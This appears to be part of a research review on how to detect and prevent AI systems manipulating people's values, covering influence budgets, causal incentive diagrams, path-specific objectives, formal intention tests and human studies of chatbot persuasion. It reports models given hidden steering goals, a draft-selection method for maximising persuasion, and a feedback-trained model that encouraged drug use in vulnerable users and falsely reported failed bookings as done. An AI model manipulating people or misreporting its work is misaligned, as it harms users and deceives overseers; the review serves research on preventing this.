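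The authors point out that this problem involves no intelligent adversary, and they see it as a general challenge of rapid technological change, not as part of alignment. But once the presumption is adopted, a manipulator could exploit it. For example, a cult that gathers small groups around a fire to hear a charismatic leader resembles ancestral life more than a university does. The presumption also has to be adopted before anyone consults the future selves, because the mad majority might vote to abolish it.

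### Listing welcome influences in advance

In reply to a post about the 2021 proposal, Christiano suggested that people could decide beforehand which influences they welcome, instead of judging influences one at a time. The post argued that people must judge an AI's plans in foresight, before the plans have changed them. It also warned that evaluators can start judging in hindsight without noticing, if they give up on understanding a strange future and just check whether its inhabitants seem happy.

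Christiano agreed that realistic futures are too complicated for people today to judge, and that the paperclip example is very unrealistic in this respect. He and his colleagues call the dangerous outcomes "flourishing-prime" because they are so hard to tell from real flourishing. But he intended people to make "something more like a whitelist" of the things they do want to be influenced by, instead of using foresight to work out whether an AI's action was manipulative. He expected choosing these influences to resemble the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow.

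A list handles therapy and philosophy courses well, because the person asked for them. It can also allow the friend's letter if she lists the friend, since she may know whose arguments she wants to hear even though she can't list an argument she has never heard. She can also list normal air, food and daily life without knowing how losing them would affect her mind.

Christiano also mentioned a difficulty that Dai often raises, which is that people's views develop largely through contact with other people, who compete for influence. If an AI adviser helped the friend find the most persuasive wording, the letter may still be on the list and may also be manipulation. Christiano thought it could be hard to separate the social influences that people want from such manipulation. He wasn't very confident that people would find it easy to become the kind of people they would want to defer to, even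 without an alignment problem.

A list can also be too strict. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* observed that people find it more acceptable to press an unwelcome argument on someone when the consequences of not acting are severe. A man who has listed only sport and music may need somebody to talk him out of drinking. He could allow exceptions for emergencies, but then the AI would have to decide what counts as one. He could also revise the list each year, but the influences he had already allowed would affect what he put on it.

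### A budget of ordinary influence

An entry such as "philosophy lessons" still leaves the AI free to choose the lessons. The commenter who told Harms that an AI should carry out instructions in the usual way also wanted to limit its influence on the person, with the limit for each request based on how much influence such requests ordinarily involve. An AI that wasn't sure how much influence the person wanted would ask, as it would about any other detail. Ideally, protecting the person's safety and ability to communicate wouldn't count toward the limit.

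The simplest version charges only for influence above the budget *b*:

r(a) − λ × max(0, d(a) − b)

This solves the earlier problem, where no penalty weight made the assistant give honest advice. With a budget of 0.3, advice (reward 1, shift 0.3) scores 1 at every weight λ, while manipulation (reward 5, shift 0.9) scores 5 − 0.6λ, so the assistant gives advice whenever λ is above about 6.7. Any budget above 0.15 and below 0.9 works with a suitable weight.

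Lists and budgets correct different errors:

| Case | Error | Advance list | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's rare, correct argument | false alarm | helps if she listed the friend | no, because the shift is unusually large |
| Philosophy course | false alarm | helps | helps unless the course is exceptionally good |
| Therapy | false alarm | helps | helps |
| A lie about a shop | miss | no, because shopping news is welcome | no |
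| Every option pushes the same way | miss | only if she leaves the source off the list | only if the push is larger than usual |
| Many small steps | miss | no, if conversation is on the list | helps if it covers the running total |
| Preventing a welcome change | miss | helps if she listed that kind of book | helps if the AI must also avoid unusually little influence |
| Most air causes madness | both | helps if she listed normal air | helps if it treats normal air as ordinary |

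A budget doesn't stop Harms's propagandist, because he can pay an AI to use its permitted influence in his favour. Suppose two philosophy lessons would each shift a woman's values by 0.3, which is within the budget. The first earns the AI 1 point. The second favours the propagandist's school of thought, and his payment brings its total to 2. Since neither lesson exceeds the budget, the AI chooses the second at every weight λ.

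Suppose a man pays an AI to choose lessons that lead philosophy students into his school, which is one of five they commonly join. Among 1,000 students, ordinary lessons might leave about 200 in his school, while the AI would leave nearly all of them there. Anyone with records of the whole group could see the difference. But one student's values can't show whether the AI chose her lessons because they were good or because he paid for them, since students who take ordinary lessons often change their values as much and join the same school.

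## Asking why the option was chosen

Detecting the propagandist's payment requires asking why the AI picked those lessons. Several researchers have proposed testing the selection instead of the effect, by asking whether the AI would have picked the same option if its effect on the person's values had not counted in its favour. If so, the change in her values was a by-product. If not, the AI picked the option at least partly to change her values.

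### Cats, pandas and clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this question precise with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for each thing that matters and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A square marks the AI's decision, a diamond marks the utility it maximises, and circles mark everything else. One of their examples is a recommender system that shows posts to a user and earns a reward when she clicks. Its diagram contains two routes from the posts to the clicks:

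posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The first route is harmless because the user clicks on posts that match interests she already has. On the second route, the posts change her opinions, and her new opinions lead her to click more.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which an AI suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she does, it changes her opinion of pandas and she clicks on every panda post after it. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125), and five panda posts get 2 (0.4 × 5), so an AI that maximises clicks shows pandas.

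To see whether her change of opinion explains this choice, keep the panda posts but suppose that her opinion had stayed as the cat posts would have left it. She would then click on each panda post with probability 0.4, for an average of about 0.66 clicks. Because 0.66 differs from 2, the AI has an instrumental control incentive over her opinion. In general, an AI has such an incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision *d* for which

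E[U with X as *d* would have left it] ≠ E[U]

Both averages account for what the AI knows when it decides. On the left, only the AI's influence through X changes, and all other effects of its actual decision stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Designers can therefore check for one before they have any numbers, provided they know what causes what. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The definition also excludes side effects, so there may be no incentive to change X even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way.

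Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the route through opinions by rewarding the AI for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The panda posts would then score 0.66 and the cat posts 0.97, so the AI would show cat posts. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, without including the effect of earlier posts. Designers could train the model on posts shown individually, but the commenter warned that using only one post per user would leave little training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

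### Giving no credit for changed values

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this repair into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what one wants from it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part:

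score(a) = E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ]

Here Z is the course of the person's values over time, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the course her values would have taken after the default. Everything except her values responds to the action *a* as it really would.

Unlike an impact penalty, this approach doesn't penalize the AI for shifting a person's values, but it removes any reward for doing so. No penalty weight could get the earlier assistant to give honest advice, which earned 1 point while manipulation earned 5. Suppose 4.5 of those 5 points came from what the user had been persuaded to want. Without those 4.5 points, manipulation scores 0.5, while advice still scores 1 and silence 0, so the assistant gives advice. The designers have no weight to tune, and advice loses no points for changing the user's mind.

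Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the calculation holds the person's position fixed, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way.

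They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it finds it. But an AI that had accidentally radicalised someone would adapt to his new views in the same way, so it would have no reason to undo the damage.

Designers still have to choose the fixed course, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so: simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how such values usually develop, or keeping the values as they are now. The researchers consider the first the most principled. All three are baselines and share many of the difficulties described earlier, but a poor choice does less damage here than in a penalty. If an AI assumes that the student whose faith will fade at university will stay devout, it may buy her a three-year subscription to a church magazine that she soon stops reading. But it has no reason to keep her in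 the church, because its score is calculated as if she will stay devout whatever it does.

Removing the incentive doesn't always stop the influence. In a second experiment, the researchers trained recommenders on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

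The method therefore needs the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. The paperclip example relies on a similar assumption, that subtle manipulation hardly ever happens by chance. This assumption may fail in ordinary cases. For example, the content a user finds most interesting, given his current views, may also radicalise him, and an AI could show it to him purely because it is interesting. One example can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

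### The sword shop

Armstrong and Gorman describe a case in which the repair can fail. An AI matches players in a mobile game with the goal of getting them to spend money on weapons. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may blame the defeat on the weapon and buy one. They cite a patent for a matching system of this kind.

In their first version, the shop sells a plain longsword and a much flashier, more expensive sword. The newcomer knows the two are equally good. If he loses to an opponent with the flashy sword, he comes to overrate it and buys it, so an AI that maximises sales picks that opponent. Suppose the designers instead reward the AI for what he would have bought with his original opinion of the weapons. He would have bought the cheaper longsword whichever opponent he met, so the AI no longer gains by misleading him. But it doesn't lose anything by misleading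 him either, so it might still pick the opponent with the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman note that such repairs often permit bad policies and remove only part of the incentive to choose them.

In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an expert use it makes the newcomer overrate it, as before, but also teaches him how to fight with one. The AI now has to predict what a player would buy if he had learned to use the mace but still thought the two weapons equally good. Its data contain no such player, because the skill and the opinion always change together. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

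- **Players buy the weapon they think is best.** This player would then buy the cheaper longsword, and the AI has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace.
- **Players buy the weapon they know how to use.** This player would then buy the mace, so the AI chooses the opponent with the mace, just as it did before the repair.

If the AI learns the second explanation, the newcomer ends up with the same inflated opinion of the mace and the same bill, even though his opinion no longer counts in the AI's favour. More data may not help much, because the AI might eventually meet an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks, and then base its treatment of every player on him.

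In the comments, one of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives* agreed that an AI without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the term to stress this difference. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than that, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

### Intention, and compared with what

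People usually ask why an agent chose an option by asking what it intended. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start with the idea that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been sure of getting it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

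Their definition builds on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In that version, the agent's action *a* is compared with a reference set of alternatives, REF(a). The agent intends to affect the outcomes O if they belong to some set O′ for which

EU(a) ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of EU(a′, with O′ as *a* would have left it)

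and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the inequality. The second condition keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of O′.

The reference set can change the result. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can take a job that impresses his girlfriend or one that pleases his parents. Each pays $1,000. He values the money at 5, impressing her at 3, pleasing them at 2, and working at −1. The first job is worth 7 to him and the second 6, so he takes the first.

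- Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Getting either for free would be worth only 5 or 3 to him at home, but getting both would be worth 8.
- Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. If the second job impressed her too, it would be worth 9.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the reference set adjustable because comparing an action with every alternative sometimes gives odd results. They suggest using the default action, and in some cases adding what society regards as the moral choice. But someone then has to decide which alternatives matter, as with the sensitivity test.

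Near-copies cause even more trouble here, because a single copy hides the AI's intention, while it took 99 to make the paperclip advert look typical by outlier distance. Suppose the reference set for the advert includes one copy with a different background colour. That copy is already as good for the AI as the original without any guaranteed outcome, so the inequality holds even when O′ is empty. By this definition, the AI then intends nothing by showing the original.

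The definition also has trouble when all the options have the same effect. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would have occurred under every policy available to it. Every advert in the shoe shop leaves every customer devoted to blue shoes, so by this standard the AI never intends that result. The result could count as intended if the AI could also show no advert.

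Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which doesn't require knowing the AI's goals. The tester guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the AI changes what it does. For example, suppose the tester lets an AI learn that a viewer already loves paperclips. If the AI then stops showing her the advert, making her love paperclips was probably one of its reasons for showing it.

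It is difficult to change the outcome without changing anything else. When the researchers asked GPT-4, now an old model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. One explanation they offer is that the added sentence made the model recognise what it was translating.

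### Does a good adviser care what people conclude?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. He thinks this design fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he expects the most important use of very capable AI to be discovering important truths, especially about AI safety, and explaining them to people. An adviser that doesn't care what its listeners end up believing will explain things badly. He wants one like a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight. Such an adviser chooses its words for their effect on people's beliefs, and those beliefs are entangled with people's desires.

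Designers could try to separate the two by rewarding the AI for what people understand and treating their values as delicate. But understanding and caring often change together, as the skill and the opinion do in the mace example. If nearly everyone who follows a lecture on pig brains comes to care more about pigs, the AI will have little evidence about people who followed it and didn't come to care more. It may learn to treat caring more as a sign that the lesson worked, which would give it a reason to show the harrowing film instead.

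One commenter suggests that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, but not try to influence their conclusion. If someone understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a bias, the AI would not try to overcome the bias. Teachers do something similar when they ask students to explain a theory that the students reject. This suggestion answers much of Byrnes's objection, since the AI still tries to make its explanations succeed. But it doesn't settle which arguments the AI should explain first. People rarely have time for all of them, so an AI could steer someone by explaining every argument on one side perfectly and never reaching the other side.

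**Permit only short-sighted influence.** Another commenter would stop the AI from optimising its influence on people's beliefs, except in certain permitted ways. Suppose it is helping a company write the document that describes how the company's models should behave. The AI may help the staff understand the relevant considerations, but it should ignore what might follow from their new beliefs. If it suspects they are about to make a mistake, it should leave a note explaining why, instead of framing the discussion to get a different result. The commenter accepts that this would make the AI somewhat less useful, and shares Byrnes's worry that an AI with long-term goals might erode the rules.

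In the panda example, short-sightedness works well. An AI that optimizes only for the next click shows a cat, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. But short-sightedness also favors clickbait, so someone still has to decide which immediate effects the recommender may optimize for.

A third commenter points out that a conspiracy theorist can be as sincere as the disagreeable nerd and as keen to be understood, but is wrong. Asking why an adviser chose its words will not reveal such an error, and the adviser may not know about it either.

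### Two cases where the tests disagree

Suppose an AI ranks 100 articles by how interesting a man will find them. The top article scores 0.9 and the next 0.7. Reading the top article would also raise the weight he puts on a militant cause from 0.1 to 0.6, while any of the others would leave it at 0.1. The mean weight across the 100 articles is 0.105, so the top article's outlier distance is 0.495 and the sensitivity test flags it. The article passes the selection test, because the AI would have picked it even if his values were certain to stay the same. The friend's letter on animal welfare would get the same two results if the AI chose it because the woman had asked to hear from that friend first, so someone still has to judge which of these changes is welcome.

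In the other case, the propagandist's AI can choose among 20 lessons, four for each of the five common schools of thought. None of the lessons leads to an unusual result, so the sensitivity test passes them all. The best ordinary lesson would earn the AI 1 point. The lesson it picks earns 0.8 points for teaching and 1.2 from the propagandist, who rewards the AI if the student joins his school. Without that reward, the AI would have picked the ordinary lesson, so the selection test flags its choice.

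## What has been measured with language models

The examples so far mostly assume an AI that predicts its effects on people exactly. Language models are obvious candidates for the sensitivity test because many people now ask them for advice about work, money and relationships. No published study appears to have run the whole test on a language model, but researchers have built or measured several of its parts.

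### What a trial would involve

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should work less and spend more time with her family. A tester who wants to judge the reply would:

1. give the model the same message eleven more times and keep the replies;
2. estimate what she would come to value after reading each of the twelve;
3. compute how far the reply she received lies from the average of the twelve.

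The first step is easy because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The extra replies show what the model might have said, but not necessarily what it considered. If training has taught it to favour long hours, the twelve replies may be as uniform as the shoe shop's adverts. The model's written reasoning may mention other options, but Williams and Carroll caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

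The second step is much harder, because the tester can't observe her values, and asking about them may change them. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices that different preferences would lead to in one fixed situation, such as whether the woman would accept a promotion with longer hours. But she might turn it down because she has learned that the firm is failing, even if her values haven't changed. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast an AI shifts someone's preferences, but they leave the models needed to forecast these shifts to future research.

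The tester also can't give the same person twelve different first replies and observe the effect of each. Researchers can randomly assign different replies to different people, but this gives only group averages. For any one person, at least eleven of the twelve results have to be predictions.

### Scoring a dozen replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a similar procedure but used it to make models more persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position before and afterwards. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict changes in opinion. In later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

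Using the scorer to choose among drafts raised the average effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with two open Llama models, but by only about 0.6 points with commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts were more alike, which left the scorer less to choose from. If so, that would also be a problem for the sensitivity test. These models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points in the last experiment even without the scorer, and comparing such similar drafts would have revealed little of that influence.

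A tester could use the same scores to look for manipulation by adding them up over a conversation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 12 averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A randomly chosen reply would score at least that high about one time in twenty, so a single high score is weak evidence of manipulation. Over seven turns, the average length of a conversation in the study, the difference would be much clearer. Measured from the mean, the scores would add up to about 11 standard deviations if the top-scoring reply were always sent, while random choices would typically total within about 2.6 standard deviations of zero, if the turns are independent.

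The study also found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, so the effects weren't all momentary. However, these were effects on opinions about policy, and a month is far shorter than the five years in the paperclip example.

### Predicting a change of mind

The 2.3-point gain came from acting on a model's predictions with real people, so it is good evidence that a model can learn something about the effects of alternative replies. Models without such training predict these effects poorly.

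Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that the post's author credited and one that the author didn't. Eight language models played the author and judged each reply separately. Guessing would be wrong half the time; the best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong about 41% of the time, and the worst about 46%.

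This is close to the comparison the test needs, since the person stays the same and the reply varies. Some of the models' apparent errors may not be mistakes, because an author might not credit a good reply if an earlier one had made the same point. The pattern of errors is still worrying, because authors were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A test that relied on the models would tend to underestimate the effect of messages that are emotional or bring in new material, which a manipulator might well use. Polling several models wouldn't help much, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with the human authors.

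*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday advice, with 1,035 participants in Britain and the United States asking GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful or helpful. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

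The predicted and actual shifts had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, so the models had some ability to predict them. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the same average shift for everybody would have been almost as accurate. Giving the models each participant's demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

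The sensitivity test would be harder in one way, because the AI has to predict the effects of replies that nobody has read. It would be easier in another, because errors shared by all the replies cancel out. If a model's predictions of how far the woman would move are five points too high for all twelve replies, their average is also five points too high, so the outlier distance is still correct.

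Measuring the effects directly would avoid these errors but require many participants. If shifts varied as much as they did in the study, a tester would need about 170 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting that one reply moved people five points further than the others. Testing twelve replies to one message would take about 2,000 people.

Looking for manipulative language is much easier, but it doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with existing methods for detecting deception, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relation to how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

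### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Other researchers have measured influence on people without predicting it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two invented health supplements to choose. They rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. They could then act on their position, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

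Participants learned about the subject in one of three ways, assigned at random:

- **Explicit steering.** They chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** They chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to use such tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
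- **Cards.** They read a set of short arguments that favoured one option.

The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The first three rows cover only people who initially leaned away from the option that Gemini or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
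| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance. In health, it changed more minds than the cards did only when instructed to manipulate. The differences in donations and in payments for supplement trials were too small to rule out chance.

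The baseline is a set of cards that make a one-sided written case for the same option. The study therefore measures how much more a chat moves people than the cards do, not how much it moves them compared with no persuasion at all. This matters because the cards were themselves persuasive. The health cards, written as user reviews, worked unusually well, which the researchers suggest may partly explain why Gemini looked weak on health.

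Comparing the two chat groups comes closer to the sensitivity test, since both involve things Gemini could have said. Instructions to manipulate raised the share who changed sides by about 3 percentage points in policy and finance and by 14 in health. But Gemini had a hidden goal in both groups, so this comparison can't show the effect of having one. Measuring that effect would require a group that chatted with Gemini when it was only trying to help. The researchers generated conversations of this kind, but only with simulated participants.

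A language model also checked the policy chats for eight manipulative tactics. These appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet nearly the same share of people changed sides in both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Manipulative language was also a poor predictor of influence in the results on everyday advice.

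The study measured beliefs, preferences and small actions within a single session, but not values. Someone who moves money to the risky fund may just expect a better return. Support for a policy is closer to a value, but it also depends on what a person thinks the policy would do, and the study did not separate the two. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reference average from British users could make ordinary influence on Indian users look unusual.

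### Comparing chats with citizens' deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a baseline closer to careful reflection: the results of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. In the study, 4,088 American participants each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers then compared the average change of opinion on 65 proposals with the poll results.

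Opinions tended to move in the same direction after the policy chats as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. This is mildly reassuring, though Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes can come from very different processes. Unlike the polls, the chats didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, so a sensitivity test comparing them with one another would have flagged little. But the comparison with the polls could have revealed whether the models all shifted views in the wrong direction.

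### Learning to manipulate from user feedback

In a 2024 experiment, Williams and Carroll took a small Llama model whose safety training made it behave well almost everywhere and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

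Even when only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model could treat two nearly identical people differently because one seemed gullible. Averaging influence over a group can hide this kind of targeting. If a model shifts 2% of its users by 50 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is one point. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the change in the model.

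Mixing in safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With this filtering, however, the booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying to them, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

Comparing only the trained model's replies might not reveal this, since many of them would discourage the trip. Before the feedback training, the model mostly admitted the error, so the discouraging reply would stand out more among replies from that earlier version.

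Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would favour them and is used to train other models. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on artificial prompts it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to distort a user's judgement. Among real conversations on which Claude's users gave feedback, those with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, and the mix of users who gave feedback may have changed.

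They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. But their method could have detected such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.
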